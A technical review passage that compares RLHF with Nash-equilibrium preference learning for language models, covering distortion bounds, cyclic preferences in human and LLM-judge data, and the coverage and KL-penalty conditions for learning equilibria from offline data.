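|---|---|---|
| Two people prefer red, three prefer blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same five people, with green added | Red | Blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

Each policy gave the listed colour with probability close to 1, except for the even split in the last row. Green won in the cycle by chance, and another run could have produced red or blue. A finite sample and noisy training break the tie between the three rewards, and a policy with little KL penalty then always gives the colour whose reward is slightly higher.

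The experiment confirms that trained models can follow the voting theory, at least for one-word answers and artificial voters. It does not establish that blue is the better choice, since two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, which can produce a sensible compromise but can also put bland answers ahead of distinctive ones. Choosing between red and blue requires some measure of how much each person cares, which pairwise votes do not record directly.

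### How much average satisfaction each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse this problem. They assume that each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response, and that a user prefers y to y' with probability

σ(s · (u(y) − u(y')))

The number s describes how reliably users choose the response they value more. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the policy always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

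The theorems consider one prompt at a time, a policy that can take any form, and an unlimited number of comparisons. Each user may supply as little as one comparison, and every response must appear in the data with some positive probability. The results use the quantity

D = (s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is close to s/2 when s is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
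|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with s |

If users choose a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 only 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. The Nash policy then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

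No method can beat D with only one comparison per user, because such data can hide strong preferences. Suppose 1% of users assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response, while the other 99% assign 0 to a and about 0.0043 to every other response. At s = 4.6, users split evenly on every pair of responses. The average utility of a is 2.34 times that of any other response, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. When each user supplies several comparisons, the lower bound still applies to any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to all others, as both Nash learning and RLHF do.

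The proof for Nash learning uses straight lines to bound the logistic curve from above and below for utility differences between −1 and 1, so average utilities limit win rates. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. If that policy's average utility were more than D times the Nash policy's, it would beat the Nash policy more than half the time, a contradiction. The RLHF proof has to apply the straight-line bound twice, which produces the square, because the Borda winner is only guaranteed to do well against the average alternative.

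A KL limit can make RLHF much worse because it may force a choice between responses that annotators rarely compared directly. The following example is modelled on the proof by Gölz and colleagues and again uses s = 4.6. One of its three responses, c, makes up 98% of the samples in the dataset.

| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
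| 5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Annotators prefer response a to response b about 70% of the time, and a's average utility is four times b's. But b beats c slightly more often than a does (5.9% against 5.1%), and nearly all the data involve c, so b gets the higher learned reward. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit leaves only a and b as realistic choices. RLHF then moves toward b, while Nash learning moves toward a because it compares a and b directly.

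This failure depends on a mismatch between the sampled responses and the reference policy. Developers may create such a mismatch by collecting comparisons of a stronger model's responses, and can avoid it by sampling from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the responses come from the reference policy. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently.

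The Nash guarantee holds for the KL penalty that developers use, as well as for a fixed KL limit. For any β, the regularised Nash policy has at least 1/D of the highest average utility available to policies no further from the reference than it is. This benchmark becomes easier to meet as β grows. A policy identical to the reference would match it exactly, because it would be compared only with itself.

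The theorems are about worst cases, so they do not show that RLHF usually performs worse. They also assume that different people's utilities can be compared, and average utility can be high even when a minority is badly served. The guarantee weakens as choices become more deterministic, because D grows with s. If people always choose the response they value more, however slight the difference, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it.

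### How often preferences are cyclic

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Xing converted the votes to log-odds and split them into a part that a single score per model can explain and a cyclic part, which made up 4.2% of the variation. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

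The votes contain a small amount of cyclic structure. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that a scalar reward loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where an evenly split vote carries one bit. The votes compare models rather than individual responses, and they pool many prompts and voters. This pooling can create cycles, and it could also hide cycles on particular prompts.

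There are more measurements for language models acting as judges, and these matter because such models label many preference datasets. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two judges to compare three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports similar rates of non-transitivity for judges of long-form answers.

| Judge | Material | Share of cyclic judgements |
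|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval instructions | 4–8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval instructions | 21–23% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |

Flipping a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that this judge could not tell which answers were better and fell back on biases, including favouring answers based on their order. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions and both orders, they found no cycles among 20 models. Many cycles in AI-labelled data may therefore be errors, and today's stronger judges may make fewer.

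*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices can come from several orderings, each consistent on its own. This may explain some cycles, because combining the orderings can produce one, just as combining the votes of three consistent annotators can.

*BallotRank* (2026) finds a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head-to-head, in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 74% of 22,309 online polls. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of elections have a Condorcet winner. Another 8% lack one because of ties but have an option that loses to no other. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle. That share varies greatly by subject and is 35% for rankings of cities.

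*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates random populations ranking three responses and finds cycles in about 6% of the populations. As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1. This result assumes that preferences are random, but people often agree that some responses are bad. A cycle among poor responses also does not affect the unpenalised Nash policy if one good response beats them all.

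The two methods can give different results even when the preferences contain no cycles. Xing gives an example in which A is the best of three responses and B the second best, but annotators find A's advantages hard to notice. They prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time, and B to C about 88% of the time. A beats both alternatives, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest reward because B beats C so often.

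Election data give a rough idea of how often such disagreements happen. Across the 2022 collection, each voting rule, including Borda, selected the Condorcet winner at least 88% of the time when one existed. Borda's lowest rate was 77%, for rankings from Formula 1 races and seasons. Nobody has published a comparable figure for responses in a preference dataset.

Keeping a cycle is not always an advantage either. Annotators may favour a response for superficial reasons, such as its format or position, and these biases can differ from pair to pair. Xing shows that such biases can account for any pattern of votes, including a majority cycle, even if every annotator would give the same ranking after careful thought. A Nash policy trained on such a cycle would randomise among responses of different quality. More votes of the same kind would not help, because an even split could still mean either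 that two responses are equally good or that annotators missed the difference.

### When the two objectives agree

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, the response with the highest reward beats all the others, so reward maximisation and the Nash equilibrium both select it. Even when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, they agree whenever the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score.

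With a KL penalty, the Nash and RLHF policies usually differ even when Bradley-Terry holds. Both favour higher-reward responses relative to the reference policy, but the Nash policy depends on win rates, which level off when reward differences are large, as in the two-response table. The policies are nearly the same when reward differences are small and the RLHF penalty weight is four times the Nash penalty weight.

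*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) gives a more general condition under which the regularised Nash policy is exactly an RLHF policy whose reward is each response's average win rate against the reference policy. The condition is that for any three responses A, B and C, the probabilities that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each minus one half, add up to zero. When these sums are small but not zero, the Nash policy is this RLHF policy plus a small correction for the cyclic part of the preferences.

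A simple training algorithm repeatedly computes the best response to the current policy. Its first step maximises the same reward, which gives this RLHF policy, and the correction first appears in the second step. Koriyama and Liang conclude that two steps may capture most of the benefit if preferences are nearly transitive. Developers could judge whether the correction is worth making by using a preference model that separates the two parts, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026).

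### Minorities can disappear

If 51% of annotators prefer one response to every alternative, the maximal lottery gives that response every time, and the other 49% never see the answer they wanted. The KL penalty reduces this effect noticeably only when its weight, β, is large enough. With two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, the Nash policy gives the majority's choice 52.5% of the time at β = 0.1, but about 97% of the time at β = 0.003.

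Nash learning mixes responses when no single one beats all the others, while RLHF without a penalty settles on one, as defenders of Nash learning point out. The mixing reflects a cycle among majorities, so a minority that loses every comparison gains nothing from it. In the colour example, the minority does better under RLHF, which picks red, the first choice of the two people who lose under majority rule.

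Preserving minority views therefore requires a further change. Halpern and colleagues describe a method in which developers train several reward models whose combined choices match the population's, then sample among the resulting policies. Developers can also show users several answers or give each party an explicit weight.

### Reproducing the population's split

Some researchers want a model's answers to mirror the range of opinion, a goal known as preference matching. If 60% of people prefer y1 and 40% prefer y2, the model would give y1 60% of the time. For more than two responses under the Bradley-Terry model, each response's probability would be proportional to the exponential of its reward.

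Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium that matches the population in this way, even when Bradley-Terry holds. With two responses, for example, ordinary Nash learning gives y1 all the probability if a majority of any size prefers it.

Their game has no KL penalty, and adding one only partly helps the policy match the split in people's preferences. With an even reference policy, the Nash policy matches a 60–40 split when β is about 0.25, but a 90–10 split requires about 0.18, so no single β works for every prompt. If Bradley-Terry holds, RLHF with an even reference and β = 1 matches every split, and so does a penalised game with log-odds payoffs. But a real reference policy is far from even, and multiplying its probabilities by the exponential of the reward gives a distribution that differs from the split in preferences.

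Matching the split in annotators' preferences is not always desirable. A model that recommends films could reasonably reflect the variety of people's tastes. But if 30% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, few developers would want the model to give that answer 30% of the time.

### Is worst-case play too pessimistic?

A Nash policy prepares for the opponent that would do best against it, although no such opponent exists after training. Koriyama and Liang argue that this is more pessimistic than RLHF and may not suit the training of generative models. They propose a Markov chain, a process in which each response depends only on the previous one. Given a current response y, the chain draws the next response y' with probability proportional to

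π_ref(y') · exp((P(y' ≻ y) − 1/2) / β)

The process tends to move to responses that people prefer to the current one. Repeating this step leads to a unique long-run distribution, which replaces the Nash policy as the training target. The process converges quickly, especially when preferences are nearly transitive.

The chain can give quite different results from the Nash policy when preferences are strongly cyclic. In the earlier worked cycle at β = 0.1, the chain gives A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, compared with 0.39, 0.19 and 0.42 for the Nash policy. Dropping the worst-case objective makes the policy harder to beat in this example, as the best rival wins 51% of the time against the chain's policy and 60% against the Nash policy. The chain's distribution is only slightly further from the reference.

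The choice matters much less when preferences are nearly transitive. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two targets then share the same leading correction to RLHF, and in a simulation with 20 abstract responses they almost coincided. The objection also leaves out a benefit of worst-case play, the distortion guarantee. This guarantee holds because the Nash policy is chosen for its worst-case performance against all allowed rivals, including the one that would satisfy users most. No one has proved a similar guarantee for the chain.

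Koriyama and Liang also suggest using the chain after deployment to refine an answer until the user is satisfied. In their example, three annotators' preferences over three responses form a cycle, and one annotator keeps asking for new responses until their favourite appears. With independent samples from the Nash policy, this takes three attempts on average. If each new response is the one that most annotators prefer to the previous one, the average falls to two. But showing the three responses in random order without repeats would also take two attempts on average, so the example does not show that the preference information helps.

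## What must a fixed dataset contain for the equilibrium to be learnable?

Most of the results so far assume a known preference function or unlimited comparisons. Developers with offline data have neither.

### Distribution shift

The responses in a preference dataset come from one policy or a few, and training then produces a different policy. This mismatch, called distribution shift, allows the trained policy to exploit errors in the preference model, which is least accurate on pairs unlike those in the dataset.

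Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games*, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. They give the second player a fourth action, Rock2, which has the same payoffs as Rock. In their dataset, Rock2 is only played against Scissors, so it always wins. A learner that estimates payoffs directly from this data always plays Rock2, and an opponent can win every round with Paper. The learned policy became much harder to exploit when they used a training method that lowers the estimated value of rarely logged actions.

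Pessimism means lowering estimates where data are thin. With only one player, a pessimistic learner can do well if the data cover the best policy well. Suppose one response has an average reward of 0.8 over 1,000 ratings, and another has a single rating of 1.0. The learner might value the first at 0.77 and the second at 0.1, and choose the first. Good coverage keeps the best policy's lowered value close to its true value, so any policy the learner ranks above it must be nearly as good. Gaps elsewhere in the data therefore do little harm.

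In a game, the value of a response depends on what the opponent does. A policy is an equilibrium only if no player gains by switching to another policy, so the learner also needs data on the alternative policies, including bad ones.

### Nine pairs or forty-five

Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses, y1 to y10, which form 45 pairs. About 400 labels are enough to estimate one pair's preference probability to within five percentage points.

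If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the learner needs only nine pairs: y1 and y2, y2 and y3, and so on up to y9 and y10. Each preference probability gives a difference in reward. Adding up the differences along this chain gives the reward difference between any two responses, and so the preference probability for every pair. The errors also add up, so the standard error of the reward difference between y1 and y10 is about three times that of a single pair in the chain.

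Without transitivity, the chain gives no information about the other 36 pairs, so in general the learner needs all 45.

The exception is when the equilibrium is a single response and there is no KL penalty. If y1 beats each of the other nine responses, those nine comparisons are enough to show that y1 is the equilibrium. If the equilibrium mixes three responses, the learner needs the 24 pairs that include at least one of them. With a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, so all 45 pairs matter, though pairs of two rare responses matter very little.

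Developers do not know in advance which nine pairs they will need. If they could request new labels, they could run a knockout tournament of nine comparisons to find one candidate, then use about six more to compare it with the responses it had not yet faced. With a fixed dataset, they cannot add any needed pairs that are missing.

### Why data on the equilibrium are not enough

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, distinguish three levels of coverage.

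| Condition | What the data must include |
|---|---|
| Single-strategy coverage | Both players using their equilibrium strategies |
| Unilateral coverage | One player using its equilibrium strategy while the other does anything |
| Uniform coverage | Every combination of actions |

Single-strategy coverage fails even in a game with two responses. If annotators always prefer A to B, both players answer A at equilibrium. A dataset that only compares A with A and B with B covers this equilibrium, but its labels are random and don't show which response annotators prefer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use an example with the same payoffs to prove that covering the equilibrium is not enough.

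Cui and Du prove the stronger result that even one missing deviation can make the equilibrium impossible to learn. They construct two games in which player one tries to maximise the payoff and player two tries to minimise it. The games differ in a single payoff.

| | Player two plays b1 | Player two plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player one plays a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Player one plays a2 | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

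The equilibrium is a1 and b1 in game 1, and a2 and b2 in game 2. The dataset contains the three shared outcomes equally often and never contains a2 against b1. It includes the real game's equilibrium and every deviation from it except one, but it looks the same in both games.

The duality gap, also known as exploitability, is the total amount the players could gain by switching to their best responses. It is zero exactly at equilibrium. Whatever policies a learner chooses, their duality gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games. More data of the same kind cannot lower this bound.

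The same problem can occur with preferences. Suppose two of the ten responses each beat the other eight, but the dataset never compares those two with each other. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is whichever of the two wins, and comparisons of the other 44 pairs can't determine which. Giving each of them half the time limits the risk. But if annotators always prefer one to the other, a policy that always gives the preferred one wins 75% of its comparisons against this even split.

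Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough for every game. A particular game may still be learnable from less, and extra assumptions can make up for missing data. If Bradley-Terry holds, for example, the missing preference can be calculated from the preferences between the other pairs. They also show that unilateral coverage is sufficient. Their algorithm lowers the estimated payoffs when it computes player one's policy and raises them when it computes player two's, since player two wants low payoffs. It makes both adjustments larger where there is less data.

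### Putting a number on coverage

A pair that appears once in a million comparisons is technically covered, so the theorems also need a measure of how well the data cover each pair. Let ρ(y, y') be the probability that a logged comparison puts y against y'. For a single prompt, Cui and Du's coverage constant is

C = max over all y and y' of max(π*(y), π*(y')) / ρ(y, y')

The numerator is the pair's highest possible probability when one player uses the equilibrium policy π* and the other deviates. If C is 1,000, some relevant pair is 1,000 times rarer in the data than it would be under a deviation. If a relevant pair is missing from the data, C is infinite.

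For games with several steps, their algorithm has a duality gap of at most about

√(C · S · A · B · H³ / n)

Here S is the number of possible situations, A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, H is the number of steps and n is the size of the dataset. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) reduces the factor A · B to A + B. Its method estimates the uncertainty of a whole mixed strategy directly, whereas the earlier method estimates the uncertainty for each pair of actions and adds these up. The direct estimate is smaller because errors in separate payoffs partly cancel.

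Unilateral coverage is also provably sufficient for any number of players with separate payoffs. The data needed grows with the sum of the number of actions available to each player, whereas earlier methods would have depended on the product. For five players with ten actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is 100,000.

Even a sum is far too large when every possible response counts as an action. *Beyond Pessimism* therefore measures coverage within a function class G, the set of payoff functions that the learner considers possible. In practice, G could be every preference function that a particular neural network can represent. For one prompt, each pair of responses has an extrapolation factor:

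D²(y, y') = max over g and h in G of (g(y, y') − h(y, y'))² / average of (g − h)² over the logged pairs

If D² is small for a pair of responses, any two candidate functions that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree on that pair, even if the data never include it. Unilateral coverage requires the average of D² to stay below a constant C whenever one response comes from π* and the other from any deviating policy. With many prompts, the average is also taken over prompts.

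The table applies this definition to the ten responses when the equilibrium is y1 alone. The logged pairs appear equally often.

| Candidate payoff functions | Logged pairs | Coverage constant C |
|---|---|---|
| Any preference function | All 45 | 45 |
| Any preference function | The nine that include y1 | 9 |
| Any preference function | The chain from y1 to y10 | Infinite |
| Differences in a scalar reward | The chain from y1 to y10 | 81 |
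| Differences in a scalar reward | All 45 | 9 |

The chain has a finite constant only when the learner assumes a scalar reward. The constant is 81 because estimating y1 against y10 means adding nine differences, each of which appears in only a ninth of the data. But the guarantee holds only if G contains the true payoff function, so it does not apply when the true preferences form a cycle, which a scalar reward cannot represent.

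### A pessimistic algorithm for the preference game

Ye and colleagues give an offline algorithm for the KL-regularised preference game. It starts with N candidate preference functions, which must include the true one.

1. **Estimation.** The learner picks the candidate P̂ that makes the n logged labels most likely.
2. **Confidence set.** The learner keeps every candidate P whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the logged pairs, are at most log(N/δ). The true function is in this set with probability at least 1 − δ.
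3. **Max-min policy.** The learner chooses the policy with the highest penalised payoff against the worst combination of a rival policy and a preference function from the set.

With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the functions in the set differ from P̂ by at most about four percentage points on a typical logged pair. They may disagree completely on pairs unlike those in the data, so the third step gives a policy little credit for wins that depend on such pairs.

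At equilibrium, the policy's worst-case payoff is one half. With high probability, the learned policy's worst-case payoff falls short of this by at most

√(32 · C · log(N/δ) / n)

Halving this bound takes four times as much data. With C = 10 and the same N and δ, a bound of 0.05 requires about 2.2 million comparisons, although worst-case formulas like this one usually overstate how much data is needed.

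The proof shows why unilateral coverage is the relevant condition. Because the true preference function is in the set, the learned policy's pessimistic value is no higher than its true worst-case payoff. That pessimistic value is also at least as high as that of π*, because the learner chose the policy that maximises it. The learned policy's worst-case payoff can therefore fall below that of π* by at most the amount that pessimism undervalues π*. This amount depends on errors in comparisons between π* and its rivals, so the data do not have to cover the learned policy.

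In this theorem, C compares the error in π*'s estimated win rate against a rival with the average error on the logged pairs, taking the worst case over all rivals. Ye and colleagues also prove a more flexible bound for when the data barely cover the most damaging rival. This bound can use a better-covered rival that does nearly as much damage, but it adds a term for the difference in damage.

The third step is impractical for a neural network because it requires searching over every plausible preference function for every policy. A variant that subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated preference is easier to approximate but can have a larger coverage constant. Ye and colleagues did not test either algorithm on language models. *Beyond Pessimism* proves a faster rate, 1/n instead of 1/√n, without pessimism and still assuming unilateral coverage.

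In their experiments, they trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model offline, using IPO on a fixed set of comparisons, and another online, over three rounds with newly labelled comparisons in each. The online model won 78% of comparisons against the offline one. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate against GPT-4 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for the offline model. This fits the theory, but the online method also used more labels per prompt, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference.

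### Experiments with several agents

Zhang and colleagues study games with any number of players, each with its own reward, when the dataset contains preferences but no rewards. Each record contains two complete plays of the game and a label from each player showing which play it prefers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards are linear in known features, so cyclic preferences cannot arise.

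They prove that unilateral coverage is again sufficient. For each combination of policies, their algorithm calculates a high estimate of what each player could earn by deviating and a low estimate of what it earns by not deviating. It then picks the combination with the smallest total difference. This search is too slow to run in practice, so their experiments use a simpler method that learns a reward from the preferences, then trains the agents on it with a penalty for actions that are rare in the data.

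They tested it in four simulated environments:

- **Spread:** agents try to occupy different landmarks without colliding.
- **Tag:** a team chases a prey whose policy is fixed.
- **Reference:** each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other one knows.
- **Overcooked:** two cooks prepare and serve dishes together.

The datasets contained 960 plays for Overcooked and 38,400 for each of the others, with ten times as many pairs labelled by a simulated annotator. Zhang and colleagues varied the mixture of players. In the "unilateral" plays, every agent was an expert except one, which was less well trained.

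| Dataset | Expert | Unilateral | Less trained | Random | Reference score | Overcooked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −29.0 | 3.4 |

Higher scores are better. Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of unilateral data, which was large in Overcooked and absent in Reference. Adding random play produced the improvement in Reference. A reward model trained only on expert play had few bad plays to contrast with good ones, and its predictions were nearly uninformative. All four datasets gave similar scores in Spread, while in Tag the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

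These results show that varied data can help, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. All four tasks reward teamwork, and Zhang and colleagues measured the team's score rather than how much an agent could gain by deviating, which is what unilateral coverage is supposed to control.

Each label depends on the total reward of a play, so many ways of spreading that reward over time fit the labels equally well. The fitted reward often came in sudden spikes, which are hard for agents to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues also added a training penalty for large changes in predicted reward between neighbouring steps. The penalty raised the score from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference, but it did not help in Tag or Overcooked.

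The penalty for rare actions is a practical form of pessimism, and its effect was larger. In Overcooked, the agents scored 0 without the penalty, about 150 with a weight of 1, and 239 with a weight of 10. In Tag, their score rose from 4.1 without the penalty to 28.9 with a weight of 10.

The method did not scale well to larger teams. In Spread, the trained agents clearly outperformed random ones in teams of four but did worse than random ones in teams of seven.

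Chen and colleagues measured exploitability, using datasets that record rewards instead of preferences. They collected 10,000 plays per dataset for two poker games and a board game, and most of these datasets covered only part of the game. Their method reweights the logged plays to imitate different opponents, then trains a pessimistic best response to each. In most cases its policies were less exploitable than those of the other offline methods. On expert data, the method did about as well as simple imitation.

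They also trained a robot arm to defend three goals, using 200 recorded throws. It blocked 82% of new throws on average and 75% at its weakest goal. The same pessimistic training without changing opponents achieved 68% and 40%. Each goal received only 20 test throws, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that partial coverage can produce a more robust policy even when it is too limited to identify the exact equilibrium.

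### What coverage means for language

The original coverage constant C is useless for language models because they have so many possible responses. For C to be finite, the data must give every pair (y, y') a probability of at least π*(y') / C. For each possible deviation y, these lower bounds add up to 1/C over all y'. With K possible responses, they add up to K/C in total. The probabilities in the data add up to 1, so K/C can be at most 1, and C must be at least K.

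With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 words. No method of collecting comparisons can bring C below that number. Considering only deviations near the reference policy would lower the minimum, but a useful guarantee for arbitrary deviations has to rely on generalising from some responses to others.

Ye and colleagues doubt that offline data can provide enough coverage in practice, because they think the coverage constant "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". They cite earlier RLHF experiments in which the trained policy's probability for a response was, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times the starting policy's. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which would supply the other's training data.

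This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns the probabilities of exact strings. Two models can word the same answer differently and almost never produce the same string, yet a preference model may judge both versions accurately. The constant in Ye and colleagues' theorem depends on errors in estimated preferences, which can be small even when the probability ratios are very large.

Suppose preferences are a linear function of 1,000 known features of the two responses, such as accuracy, tone and length. A classical result in experimental design shows that well-chosen comparisons can then reduce C to about 1,000, however many responses are possible. But the comparisons have to vary every feature that matters. If all the logged answers are about 200 words long, the data do not show how annotators would judge a 2,000-word answer, and a rival policy could exploit whatever the preference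 model predicts for answers of that length.

Many preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so the model has to learn about most features by generalising across prompts. When Ye and colleagues trained their larger preference model, they used several pairs per prompt where they could, partly because their theorem depends on coverage.

Developers can't check the coverage condition before training, because C depends on the equilibrium policy they are trying to find. They could compare the trained policy with strong rival policies afterwards, but that would require new labels.

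## Can the KL penalty replace explicit caution about thin data?

*Beyond Pessimism*, which Yuheng Zhang, Claire Chen and Nan Jiang released in April 2026, avoids the impractical search in Ye and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm. It assumes the same kind of unilateral coverage but adds no explicit caution about thin data. The algorithm has two steps:

1. From a class G of candidate payoff functions, choose the one that best fits the n logged labels by least squares.
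2. Compute the equilibrium of the KL-regularised game as if that estimate were the true preference function.

The second step treats an estimate based on two comparisons the same as one based on two thousand. Even so, the guaranteed bound on the duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of data, while the bound for the pessimistic algorithm shrinks as 1/√n. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as much data at the first rate and a hundred times as much at the second.

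### Why small errors cost so little

Suppose 51% of annotators prefer y1 to y2, but the learner estimates 49%. Without a penalty, the learner always answers y2 and wins 49% of comparisons against y1, so its payoff is 0.01 lower than an even split. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both responses equally often, the learner answers y1 47.5% of the time instead of the optimal 52.5%. This mistake lowers its penalised payoff by only 0.0005.

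If the true figure is 50.5% and the estimate 49.5%, the unpenalised loss halves to 0.005, but the penalised loss falls by three quarters. Near-ties like this limit the unpenalised rate. An estimate from n comparisons is typically off by about 1/√n, so a learner can pick the wrong winner whenever the true margin is smaller than that. The penalty makes the policy change gradually as the estimate crosses one half, so the loss depends on the square of the error.

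### The proof

The proof first holds the opponent fixed. A policy π then earns less than the best response by exactly

β · KL(π ‖ best response)

The earlier formula for a rival's payoff against the equilibrium is a special case of this one.

Next, the proof uses the form of the best response. Its logits are the reference logits plus each response's win rate divided by β. If every estimated win rate is within e of the truth, the logits are within e/β of their correct values. When the logits of two such distributions differ by at most d, the KL divergence between them is at most d²/2. The loss is therefore at most

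β · (e/β)² / 2 = e² / (2β)

With e = 0.02 and β = 0.1, this is 0.002.

In the game, the opponent's policy comes from the same faulty estimates, so the proof also has to bound how far the whole equilibrium moves. Let ε be the largest error in any response's estimated win rate against the true equilibrium policy π*. The learned policies π̂ then satisfy

distance between π̂ and π* ≤ 2ε / β

The distance from π* is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses and both players. The KL penalty resists movement away from π* in proportion to the square of this distance, while the payoff errors push the policies away only in proportion to the distance, so the policies end up at most 2ε/β from π*.

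The bound includes only payoff errors against π* because the game is zero-sum. When both players depart from π*, an error in the estimated payoff helps one player exactly as much as it hurts the other, a property called skew symmetry. These errors cancel when the proof adds the two players' conditions. The data therefore do not have to cover matchups between the learned policies.

Combining these steps, each player's share of the duality gap is at most

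(2/β + 10/β³) · ε²

where ε² is averaged over prompts. The first term comes directly from errors in the payoffs, and the second from the movement of the equilibrium.

The last step connects ε to the data. Unilateral coverage ensures that ε² is at most C times the average squared error on the logged pairs. For least squares, that average falls as log(|G|/δ)/n, where |G| is the number of candidate functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Ignoring a constant factor, the theorem is

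duality gap ≤ (1/β + 1/β³) · C · log(|G|/δ) / n

The pessimistic proof bounds the loss by the error itself instead of its square, which is why it gives only 1/√n.

As before, G must contain the true payoff function. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where this assumption fails for a single learner that keeps collecting data. Its guarantees include an extra term for the error of the best available candidate, and this term remains even with unlimited data.

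### The cost of a small β

The table uses the earlier worked example of a cycle. It lists the best rival's win rate against the exact regularised equilibrium alongside the factor that multiplies the theorem's bound.

| β | Best rival's win rate with unlimited data | 1/β + 1/β³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 1,000,100 |

Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the target much harder to beat, but the theorem then requires about a thousand times as much data.

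The 1/β³ factor can outweigh the faster rate. Ignoring constants, the 1/n bound is smaller than the 1/√n bound only when both are below about β³, which is 0.001 at β = 0.1. The constants in the proof make the 1/n bound compare even less favourably. With a million candidates, C = 10, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, it takes more than a billion comparisons to guarantee that one player's loss is below 0.05, while the pessimistic bound takes about 2.2 million. At β = 0.003, which is within the range used for language models, 1/β³ is about 37 million.

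These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may do far better than they guarantee. *Beyond Pessimism* does not prove that the factor of 1/β³ is unavoidable, so it may come from the proof technique.

More is known about the problem with one player, who maximises a reward under a KL penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least about

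C · min(1/(β · error), 1/error²)

samples, ignoring logarithms. Here C measures how well the data cover the best policy. The fast rate therefore begins only when the target error is below about β. At β = 0.003, a learner that aims for an error of 0.01 gets no benefit from it.

### Faster toward which target?

Ye and colleagues also aim for the regularised equilibrium, so comparing their rate with the new one is fair. Unlike their bound, the new one grows as β shrinks, so it is better only when the dataset is large enough for the given β.

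The comparison with Cui and Du is different because their 1/√n result concerns the unpenalised equilibrium. Even a learner that finds the regularised equilibrium exactly is biased relative to the unpenalised one, and more data do not remove that bias.

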